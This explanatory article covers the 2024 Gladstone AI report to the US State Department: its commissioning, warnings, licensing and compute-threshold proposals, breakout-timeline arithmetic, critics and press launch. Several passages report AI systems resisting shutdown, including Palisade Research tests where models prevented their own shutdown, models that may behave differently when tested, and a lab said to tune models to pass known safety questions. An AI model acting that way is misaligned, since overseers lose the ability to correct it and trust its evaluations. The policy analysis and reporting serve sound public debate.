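# The 2024 Gladstone AI report to the US State Department: its press launch and its reception in Congress

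## What was the Gladstone report, and why did the State Department pay for it?

The Gladstone report, *Defense in Depth*, is a 247-page study of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is also called the action plan, and its 13-page executive summary circulates separately. Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy, wrote the report for the US State Department, delivered it on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public on 11 March. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that people could use advanced AI for attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and that developers could lose control of the systems they build. They asked Congress for an agency to license AI development. The State Department paid $250,000 for the work, though the first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

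Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Harris and colleagues define it as AI that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains, such as making long-term plans that would work in the real world. Billy Perrigo, who broke the story in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, defined it more loosely, as a technology that could do most tasks at least as well as a person. A system that was a poor military planner, for instance, could meet Perrigo's definition but not the report's. Neither kind of system existed in early 2024. Harris and colleagues use the term "frontier AI labs" for companies whose research aims at AGI or could plausibly lead to it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

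### The authors

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris came to the subject from Silicon Valley. Jeremie trained as a physicist and co-founded SharpestMinds, a marketplace that pairs people learning AI with mentors, according to his Penguin Random House author page. The brothers also took an AI company through the start-up incubator Y Combinator while Sam Altman ran it.

They told VentureBeat that they first had doubts in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and became seriously concerned a year later with GPT-3. GPT-3 was mostly a bigger version of GPT-2, with much the same design, but it could do far more.

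To see why that worried them, it helps to know roughly how developers make such a model. A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over and over until the model predicts text well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. For models of this type, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

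C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model with a tiny fraction of that computation. This is why people concerned about the spread of dangerous AI worry so much about weights being stolen or published.

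GPT-3 was evidence that more training compute would reliably make models more capable, and companies could buy more compute. Jeremie Harris said the model gave the brothers "a 'slope' and a 'y-intercept'", meaning a line they could extend into the future. They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, and soon afterwards decided to leave their company. They spent the next twelve months doing safety research and briefing defense and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain.

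Mark Beall, the third author, told VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department. He was later Gladstone's chief executive for a time, but left before the action plan came out. When it was published, Jeremie was chief executive and Edouard was chief technology officer. Jeremie said he started the firm because the government needed technical advice on AI risk from someone independent of the big technology companies and of groups with an ideological bias.

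Accounts differ on when Gladstone AI was founded. GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, gives the year as 2021, while VentureBeat gives 2022. Federal registration data in HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai*, an entry in a commercial database of government grants and contracts, list 23 August 2022 as the legal founding date. The brothers were probably briefing officials before they had a company.

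### From briefings to a tender

The briefings began in 2021, and Jeremie Harris said the audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. The brothers told TIME that many officials at the early sessions agreed the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team or department's job.

Late in 2021 the brothers found an office that did consider it its job. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and some of its teams share a mandate with other agencies to deal with risks from emerging technologies. The Bureau includes the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, a small office that pays for projects to counter the spread of such weapons. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*,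 a later call for proposals from the department, described the fund as especially well equipped for "unanticipated or unusually difficult circumstances".

Nonproliferation officials deal with things that others can steal, copy or export and then use to build weapons, and model weights and advanced chips both fit that description. The action plan measures policy options by the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best then in existence. The term resembles "breakout time", which arms controllers have long used for the period a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

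TIME reported that the Bureau put out a tender in October 2022, after briefings by Jeremie Harris and Beall. HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) is very probably the notice for that tender. It names no winner because it was posted on 26 October 2022, before one was chosen, but the bureau, month, subject and sum of $250,000 all match. The fund invited proposals for a comprehensive assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, especially at the research and development stage. Applicants were to address both deliberate harm by people and accidental harm, including from "misalignment", which means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The brief therefore already covered the two dangers Gladstone later wrote about, weaponization and loss of control.

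The fund expected to make a single award through a cooperative agreement, a type of federal assistance in which the agency stays involved in the work. Nonprofits, universities and companies based in the United States could apply.

According to TIME, the Bureau commissioned the assessment to inform a decision on whether it should add AI to the list of risks it monitors. The authors had already spent months telling the Bureau that the danger was real, and they then won the competition to write the assessment. This is not improper on its face, since the competition was open and few people in 2022 knew the subject, but it makes the commission weak evidence that the government had become worried independently. Most of the account of the early briefings also comes from what the Harrises told reporters. The State Department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

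### The contract and the work

Accounts differ on when the report was commissioned. TIME, citing public records, says the State Department commissioned it in November 2022. Gladstone's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, and VentureBeat also says the work began that month. October fits the notice, but applications didn't close until 28 November, so an award in November would have left the Bureau two days to choose a winner. Harris and colleagues say the project took thirteen months, which, counting back from delivery, would put its start in late January 2023. HigherGov dates Gladstone's first registration with the federal government to 1 March 2023. A tender in October, a deadline in November and a start early in the new year would explain nearly all of these dates.

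Whatever the exact day, the Bureau asked its question before the public took much interest in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the deadline.

Gladstone spoke with more than two hundred people. Harris and colleagues list American, British and Canadian government officials, the big cloud companies, AI safety groups, specialists in computing and in security, and people inside the frontier labs, some of whom they reached through informal channels. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the interviews included skeptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers, and that at the labs they spoke with executives, policy staff, safety teams and the people building the models. Gladstone also ran workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and the recommendations.

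Gladstone also produced a survey of AI technologies and research trends, written by the same three authors as the action plan. The plan's bibliography lists it as "Deliverable 2" and dates it to 2023, so the Bureau probably had some of Gladstone's thinking well before it received the 247-page plan.

### What the Bureau decided

TIME asked the State Department what had been decided about the Bureau's list but got no reply, and no public statement of the outcome has turned up since. The Bureau's later spending is easier to trace.

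On 1 April 2024, five weeks after Gladstone delivered the action plan, the same fund opened a $2 million competition, worth eight times the plan's price. HigherGov's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024) gives the opening date. The money was for protecting AI systems against theft, leaks and diversion that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and it included a trial of security measures at an AI developer outside the United States. A later call, the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, offered $4 million for work on AI models that chemists and biologists use to design molecules, which can also find new poisons. Its deadline was in November 2024. The fund issued a revised call under the same title and for the same sum in 2026,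 by which time the fund belonged to a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Another office of the old Bureau had listed AI among the technologies it meant to keep out of weapons programs in a fiscal 2024 notice from the U.S. Department of State.

So in practice the Bureau did treat AI as a proliferation problem, whatever it decided about its list. It is hard to tell how much Gladstone influenced this. The project descriptions in the fund's later calls mention neither the firm nor the action plan. Five weeks is also a short time to devise and clear a federal funding call, so some of the planning may predate the plan's delivery. The calls' stated objectives cover theft and misuse but omit misalignment, which the fund had also asked about in 2022.

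### Washington in early 2024

AI was drawing wide attention in Washington by the time Gladstone delivered its report. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT's release, policymakers had consistently taken the risks seriously but hadn't known what to do about them. Afterwards, he said, opinion polarized, with technology companies lobbying for light regulation and others calling for a complete halt.

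The main federal policy in force was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands on industry. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and had to report their safety test results and the steps they took to protect the model's weights. The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Officials like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. The order's threshold was about three hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3, and no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed.

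Crossing that line triggered only a duty to report. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that US policy used thresholds to trigger transparency and other regulatory requirements, not to make any training run illegal. The action plan also proposed a threshold above which training would be illegal.

The order rested on presidential authority alone. Agencies carried out more than a hundred tasks under it in its first year, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and another order required agencies to revise or withdraw anything they had done in line with it, according to a digest of AI policy by Rutgers (2025).

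Congress was still mostly studying AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties had held nine closed "insight forums" with executives, researchers and advocates in the fall of 2023, and were preparing a roadmap for legislation. House leaders from both parties announced a 24-member task force on 20 February 2024, six days before Gladstone delivered its report.

Congress was already familiar with licensing regimes, under which developers need the government's permission to train or release certain models. Altman, by then chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework with a licensing body at its center. A later bill that included a licensing agency could therefore have drawn on these proposals without any influence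 from Gladstone.

Congress had funded AI research and told agencies to develop voluntary standards, but it had not passed a law on AI safety. No federal law required companies to test models for catastrophic dangers or to seek permission before training them.

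## What did the report warn of and ask Congress to do, and how well does it stand up?

Harris and colleagues thought that competition between the frontier AI labs made both weaponization and loss of control more likely. They concluded that the labs could not fix this on their own and that the government had to step in.

### The two dangers and the race

*AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a CNN story by Egan, listed the report's examples of weaponization risk: cyberattacks on infrastructure, mass disinformation, drone swarms, psychological manipulation, and weapons based on biology or new materials. In one scenario, a user tells an AI system to crash the North American power grid without leaving a trace, and it does so well enough to cause a catastrophe. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, no AI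 system could fully carry out such attacks in early 2024, though there were early signs of progress. The trend worried the report's authors. Such an attack takes rare skill today, but if a model has that skill, an attacker only needs access to the model.

The loss-of-control argument takes more steps. Developers reward the behavior they want during training, rather than programming a model's goals directly, and hope the model ends up with the aims they had in mind. In 2024 nobody had a reliable way to check. A mismatch matters little in a weak system, but an AGI would be very good at finding plans, including ones its developers hadn't thought of. Good plans for almost any goal share some steps, such as gaining resources and influence and avoiding shutdown. Egan quotes the report's point that a system can't pursue its goal once it has been switched off. A system with a slightly wrong goal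 could therefore resist correction without any malice, and a capable enough system could succeed.

In support, Harris and colleagues cite *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and four co-authors. The paper proves that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, which usually means staying switched on. The theorem applies to perfect decision-makers in formal environments, so it does not show whether the models that companies train will behave this way.

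The Gladstone report acknowledged that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely, according to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* in TheStreet. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach it said had "significant limitations". Some evidence has arrived since. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, caught models preventing their own shutdown in experiments despite explicit instructions not to, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. So trained models can show the behavior that the theory predicts, at least in a test. This doesn't establish whether a model could get away with it against developers who were trying to stop it.

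The race between labs makes both dangers worse. The report predicted that the first company to reach AGI would collect most of the economic rewards, so a lab gains by building bigger systems quickly and falls behind if it spends time and money on safety measures that bring in no revenue. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that labs were increasingly hiring people who cared more about advancing capabilities than about the risks. A hurried lab may also neglect its security and leave its weights easier to steal. The report's main reason for doubting self-regulation is that a lab that slows down alone mostly hands the lead to its rivals.

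Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who shares many of the report's concerns, pointed out in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that the report traces loss of control only to systems with the wrong goals. Even if every system did what its owner wanted, companies and governments that handed decisions to AI could outcompete those that didn't, and people could give up control one sensible step at a time.

### How good was the evidence?

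Little of this reasoning was new in 2024. The new material came from Gladstone AI's conversations with more than two hundred people, especially those inside the labs. One person at a well-known lab said that releasing a certain next-generation model openly would be "horribly bad", because it could "break democracy" if someone used its powers of persuasion in an election. According to another account, a lab tested newly enhanced AI agents with no monitoring or controls, even though it did not understand their abilities well.

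The report doesn't name these people, which is understandable, since staff who criticize their employer can lose their jobs. But readers can't tell how senior they were, how much of the work they saw, or how typical their views were. Mowshowitz counted three worried lab employees in the passage on how well labs were prepared, and observed that a skeptic could reasonably take them for the three most worried people out of two hundred. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared. Jeremie Harris said that the team sought out skeptics, but a broad set of interviews only helps readers if the report also gives the number of people who held each view.

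The report's most striking numbers are personal estimates that Harris and colleagues collected privately from some experts at frontier labs. Asked for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, the experts gave answers from 4% to 20%. According to Egan, the report describes the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias. As Krietzberg reported, one of the Harrises later wrote on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20% was something of an outlier, although those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case.

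Five to ten people whom the authors chose, and who agreed to answer, can't represent the thousands who work at these companies. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to talk to researchers writing about its dangers. Higher numbers from those closest to the best systems could mean that they knew something others didn't, or that people who expect AI to be very powerful are drawn to that work. There are too few answers to tell which explanation is right.

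The question was also vague, and people could have read it as being about human extinction or something much less severe. Mowshowitz asked whether it would count if an AI effort swung a presidential election, which would certainly have irreversible global effects. As one possible reading, he used Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, and put his own estimate for that at the low end of the range.

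No AI incident that clearly fits the description happened in 2024. It is tempting to conclude that the estimates were wrong, but one quiet year is very weak evidence about a risk of this size. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a quiet year if the estimate was right ÷ chance of a quiet year if there was no risk)

If the 20% estimate was right, the chance of a quiet year was 80%, and if there was no risk, it was 100%. Someone who began the year thinking the two equally likely would end it giving the 20% estimate a probability of 44%. For the 4% estimate, the probability would fall only from 50% to 49%. If the annual risk were a steady 20%, a run of quiet years would become less than 5% likely only after fourteen years. At 4%, it would take seventy-four years. The figures are best read as a sign that some people at the labs were seriously worried,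 because they rest on too little evidence to use as probabilities.

Claims about lab security should be easier to check. Mowshowitz knew of no case in which someone had stolen a frontier lab's weights, which he found odd if security was as poor as the interviewees described. He guessed that no one had yet made a serious attempt. A year later, the Harris brothers' *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined security at data centers and AI developers, from hardware supply chains to personnel. It covers security in more detail than the 2024 report, but it isn't independent confirmation because two of that report's three authors wrote it.

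### The five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues group their recommendations into five "lines of effort", which are meant to work in sequence. The government would first stabilize the situation with temporary rules, use the time to build its own expertise, then pass permanent laws and finally extend them abroad. The report explicitly assigns the first line to the executive branch and the fourth to Congress. For the other three, the last column below follows the usual division of powers.

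| Line of effort | Main measures | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards (one to three years) | An AI Observatory to track the field, temporary rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, controls on chips and other parts of the supply chain | Executive branch |
| 2. Preparedness | Working groups across agencies, training for officials, a list of warning signs, contingency plans | Executive branch |
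| 3. Research and standards | Funding for AI safety and security research, standards for developers | Executive branch, with money from Congress |
| 4. Permanent regulation (four years and beyond) | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers | Congress |
| 5. International rules | An International AI Agency, joint supply-chain controls with allies, safeguards in international law | Executive branch, with Senate consent for a treaty |

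Mowshowitz found that the temporary rules in the first line were meant to be mostly the same as the permanent ones in the fourth, so the president would be imposing much of the system before Congress had voted on it. The report named four existing laws that might allow this, including the Defense Production Act, but noted that they might not apply. If none did, it proposed asking companies to follow the safeguards voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the big labs would agree to pause at 10^26 operations just because the government asked.

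Chips matter throughout the plan because they are physical objects from few suppliers and are therefore much easier to count than software. The report suggested tying export licenses to on-chip technology that could reveal whether someone was using the chip in a large training run. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that on-chip methods could also help countries verify that others were keeping to a treaty. According to TIME, the full text acknowledged that heavy rules could strengthen foreign chip industries and so weaken American influence over the supply. Mowshowitz also saw no explanation of why China would join a system meant to keep advanced AI in the hands of the United States and its allies, or of what would happen if it refused.

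The fourth line of effort calls for a regulator, which would need tests to decide which models are safe, but in the third Gladstone warned that tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can rig them, and a sufficiently capable model might recognize that it was being tested and change its behavior. Mowshowitz concluded that labs should not control who evaluates their models. The limits of testing also help explain why Gladstone fell back on training compute, which a regulator can measure without knowing what the model can do.

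### What Congress would have to pass

The fourth line of effort centers on a new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, which would write rules and issue licenses. Developers would need its permission to train and deploy models above a compute threshold. Training above a higher threshold would be illegal.

According to Mowshowitz's account, the full text shows how this might work with tiers based on the number of operations used in training. Tier 2 begins at 10^23 operations, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A Tier 2 developer would have to check the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and a score of 70% would move the model into Tier 3 whatever its training compute. The report describes a leak of Tier 3 weights as an irreversible event that could seriously threaten national security, and Tier 4 models as too dangerous to develop for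 the time being because of the risk of losing control.

On this scale GPT-3, trained with roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, falls in Tier 2, its successor GPT-3.5 in Tier 3, and GPT-4, which people had been using for a year, in the forbidden tier. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. TIME instead described the example ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and uncertainty about GPT-4's compute may explain the difference. Either way, the example ban sat well below the 10^26 operations at which Executive Order 14110 only required companies to file a report.

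A ceiling on the size of training runs would slow the race between labs directly, since no lab could pull ahead with a bigger run. The report said the ceiling might also reduce the pressure to make faster chips. It recommended that the agency be able to raise the ceiling as evidence of safety built up, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

Liability would cover harm that licensing failed to prevent. Developers would have a legal duty to avoid causing accidental damage, stop their systems from breaking into other people's, protect the model weights and guard against unauthorized use. Mowshowitz read this as close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. A developer could avoid that standard by volunteering for the Tier 3 rules. The report also proposed criminal penalties. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to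 make it a felony to ignore an order to stop, but he thought the offense of breaching a license's "conditions" was too vague, because it could cover almost anything.

The emergency powers would let officials act during a dangerous incident instead of after it. They could suspend licenses, order a company to halt particular activities or take precautions, and, in the extreme case, temporarily stop AI development altogether. Companies could later sue for economic losses if the order proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the label but wanted the government to have some power of this kind.

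The report's most contentious proposal was that officials "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. The report also discussed controls on publishing research that makes AI more capable. One of its examples was FlashAttention, a method that speeds up a standard calculation inside language models. Engineers across the industry use FlashAttention for ordinary work, so such controls could reach widely.

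### A worked breakout timeline

The authors chose their example thresholds with the AI breakout timeline in mind. They gave the example of a regime that would keep anyone from training a GPT-4 equivalent from scratch in less than 18 months, under worst-case assumptions. The calculation below is a simplified illustration of the idea with public figures, and the authors' own assumptions may differ. It asks how many chips someone would need to finish in exactly 18 months:

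chips = C ÷ (T × r × u)

C is the training compute, about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. T is the time available, here 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. Dividing C by T gives the speed required, roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second. The top speed of one chip is r. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the report came out, is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so u, the share of that speed they achieve, is set here at 40%. Each chip then does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training takes about 1,100 chips.

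A regulator who wants 18 months of warning must therefore stop any unlicensed group from quietly assembling 1,100 such chips. If nine months is enough, the limit can be twice as high. Both numbers are small by industry standards. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post said Meta had 350,000 H100s. If Meta could use all of them on one training run at the same efficiency, it would finish in under two days.

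The figure of 1,100 also falls every year, because better designs, cleaner training data and more efficient methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains this through "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If methods become four times as efficient, a developer can match the old model with a quarter of the chips.

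Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after someone first builds it, which is close to the rate needed to estimate a breakout timeline. Here is how each rate would change the 1,100-chip figure.

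| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | about 400 | about 140 |
| Dario Amodei | 4-fold | about 280 | about 70 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | about 19 | fewer than one |

The last entry is a reason to be careful with the highest rate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that it relies on models such as Grok 3, whose makers were thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and which later models easily beat. The commenter expected that excluding these inefficient models would bring the result close to earlier estimates. But even at Epoch AI's rate, the 1,100 chips needed in early 2024 would have fallen to about 70 by late 2026.

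Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This is the cost of getting a given benchmark score out of a model, so it doesn't belong in the formula above, which concerns training. The drop partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects in *The Price of Progress* (2025) and were left with efficiency gains of around threefold a year. The 13-fold figure still matters for weaponization, because once a model with a dangerous ability exists, the cost of using that ability soon stops being much of an obstacle.

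In a passage quoted by TIME, the authors admit that controlling AI through compute could become impractical altogether if algorithms improve far enough. They suggested that the agency explore blocking publication of research on efficiency, but conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. The simpler remedy is to keep lowering the thresholds, though another commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought it very unlikely that regulators would ever do so. A third pointed out that a legal limit on compute would itself push researchers to get more out of less compute. The compute limits are best seen as a way to gain a few years, which suits the interim rules in the first line better than the permanent ones in the fourth.

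### Objections and replies

The sharpest criticism of the report's thresholds came from people who wanted something like the plan to succeed. Mowshowitz thought tiers were the only sensible structure but that the thresholds were far too low. He saw no realistic way to ban models already in wide use, and no good case for doing so without much stronger evidence. The lowest ceiling he could imagine anyone seriously proposing was 10^27 operations, a hundred times the report's example, and he thought 10^28 was more likely. He thought the original thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain.

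Edouard Harris replied in the comments that the numbers were only examples and that the report labelled them that way in several places. He added that the field was changing so fast that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people will treat an example like a proposal, so authors should use numbers they would actually choose. He had a point, because an example that outlaws GPT-4 gives opponents an easy target, and people who see only the table will miss the disclaimers.

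On competitiveness in general, Gladstone accepted that the rules would slow some companies down, but argued that most AI work would fall outside them. It also argued that better security would help the United States compete, because a stolen model wipes out the lead of the company that paid to build it. This argument is strong, but it supports security requirements far better than it supports a ban on training.

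Greg Allen of CSIS, responding to TIME's summary of the recommendation, told the magazine that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban, barring "some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, before ChatGPT came as a shock and Executive Order 14110 followed.

Another shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's response amounts to "a de facto licensing regime", even though the president's June order set up a nominally voluntary testing program. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. It says that the administration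 revoked public access to Fable, another Anthropic model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The government lifted its export controls on Fable around the start of July, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026).

These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not outlaw any training run, so Allen's prediction about the ban has held so far. Government permission before release proved much less far-fetched, but it came through executive pressure, without the statute and specialist agency that Harris and colleagues had asked Congress for.

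The authors had also expected some support from the labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome sensible safeguards. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), one frontier developer proposed in June 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, become the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The same proposal would have written several state AI laws into federal law and then barred states from setting different rules. The proposal is much milder than the action plan, and a company might want it for commercial as well as safety reasons.

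Allen's other objection was that American law has limited reach, and he asked whether a ban on publishing model weights would just send the open-source community to Europe. Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his co-authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways around the recommendation. They were persuaded by how cheaply a user with the weights can strip out a model's safety training, and because nobody can recall a model after its release. If it later proves dangerous, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage."

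That explains why the report proposed the restriction, but it doesn't answer Allen's objection. The answer would have to come from the fifth line of effort, since a ban on publishing weights only works if other countries adopt it too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a single consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A ban in one country would do little if developers elsewhere kept publishing models that close behind the frontier.

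Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration followed the report on open weights. The NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration to gather evidence on open weights, compare it with set thresholds and restrict them only if the risks proved large enough. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes that administration's conclusion that government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". The Trump administration went further and encouraged open models in its AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025).

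David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also described real threats. In 2024 he thought AGI was still a long way off, and he noted that current models made things up and reproduced biases. He also wanted more attention to present harms such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. He liked much of the plan, especially the measures to secure the supply chain, and saw good policy ideas in all five lines of effort.

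Gladstone responded to the criticism about hype by noting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said AGI could arrive by 2028. It admitted that companies may have reasons to exaggerate, and that regulation could "prove harmful" if progress turned out slower than expected. On present harms, it replied that the government could deal with both those and future risks. Much of the plan would be useful whether or not AGI was close. Better security, trained officials and contingency plans would help against an ordinary cyberattack, but the ban on training is hard to justify unless one believes that something much more dangerous is near.

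Some critics focused on the authors' associations. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion piece in The Daily Beast, tied the proposals to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. It cited Edouard Harris's past work with MIRI and his years of posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. Harris has said he is not an effective altruist, and Mowshowitz wrote that the movement had not funded Gladstone. The connections are a fair reason to ask how the authors picked their interviewees, but they have no bearing on whether a compute threshold would work.

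Free-market critics object to the agency itself, mostly with arguments against licensing in general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued that licensing could stifle innovation, that China might not follow the same rules, and that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration that must approve each model can extract concessions from the company waiting for approval. It cites China, where a light registration scheme gradually became one in which officials withhold approval until a model fits the state's ideology.

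Mowshowitz thought the best argument against the plan was the government's poor record of regulation, and he was disappointed that the report didn't address it. Agencies often carry out rules badly and expand them later, and large companies learn to use them to their own advantage. He still favored acting, because he thought a regulator could concentrate on a few huge data centers and leave nearly everyone else alone. He argued that if the government waited until dangerous models were everywhere, it would have to police every device able to run one.

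His reply to worries like Thierer's depends on the numbers in the breakout calculation. If a breakout takes tens of thousands of chips, the rule would cover only a handful of well-known companies. If 70 chips are enough, it would also cover universities, small firms and anyone who can rent space in a data center, and enforcing it would take something much closer to the surveillance Thierer described.

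## How was the report released, and what did the coverage say?

Gladstone AI made the action plan public on Monday 11 March 2024, two weeks after delivering it to the State Department. TIME published an exclusive by Billy Perrigo at 9 a.m. Washington time that day. Perrigo had obtained the text in advance, which gave him time to interview the Harris brothers and to send an outside expert a summary of the proposed ban on large training runs. Other newsrooms started later and had less to work from, so much of the later coverage was about his article.

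### The launch

TIME ran two stories that day. The exclusive described the dangers and the recommendations, while *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* covered the concerns of unnamed people inside the labs. One worried about what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain an AGI, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab believed the lab was gaming its safety tests by adjusting a model to pass questions the lab knew in advance. Teaching a model to hide a dangerous behavior this way is easier than removing the behavior.

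Edouard Harris compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a lab pulls the trigger, nothing happens, and it pulls the trigger again. Jeremie Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who feared that going public would cost them their influence over later decisions. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME. The story does not give the number of employees who shared the fear in its headline, though the headline makes it sound general. Both stories also invited lab employees with concerns to contact Perrigo on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

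Gladstone put up its own web page the same day. The firm called its work the "first-ever assessment" of proliferation and security risks from weaponized and misaligned AI, in a passage that beSpacific quoted. Jeremie Harris said in a video on the site that safety and security in advanced AI seemed "pretty inadequate" for the risks ahead. Edouard Harris, the lead author, posted a summary thread on X. Visitors could open the 13-page executive summary immediately but had to request the full text and wait for an email.

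By early evening in Washington, people could read the full text without waiting, because Covarrubias (2024) had shared a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI Safety Action Plan*, after reading the summary and skimming the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz requested the text from Gladstone as a member of the media, which he thought he probably was by then. The version he discusses in *On the Gladstone Report* has 284 pages, or 161 without the appendices, references and acknowledgements. TIME had described a 247-page document, so Gladstone may have revised or reformatted the plan between delivery and release.

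CNN followed on Tuesday 12 March with a story by Matt Egan, who credited TIME with breaking the news. Egan also interviewed Jeremie Harris, drew on a related document that Gladstone had published, and included material that Perrigo had left out, such as the lab experts' estimates of the chance of an irreversible incident in 2024. The Australian outlet 9News ran what looks like an earlier version, in which Egan wrote only that the authors "said" the State Department had commissioned the report, and he cited the department's 2022 funding notice as support. CNN removed this qualification after an official confirmed the commission.

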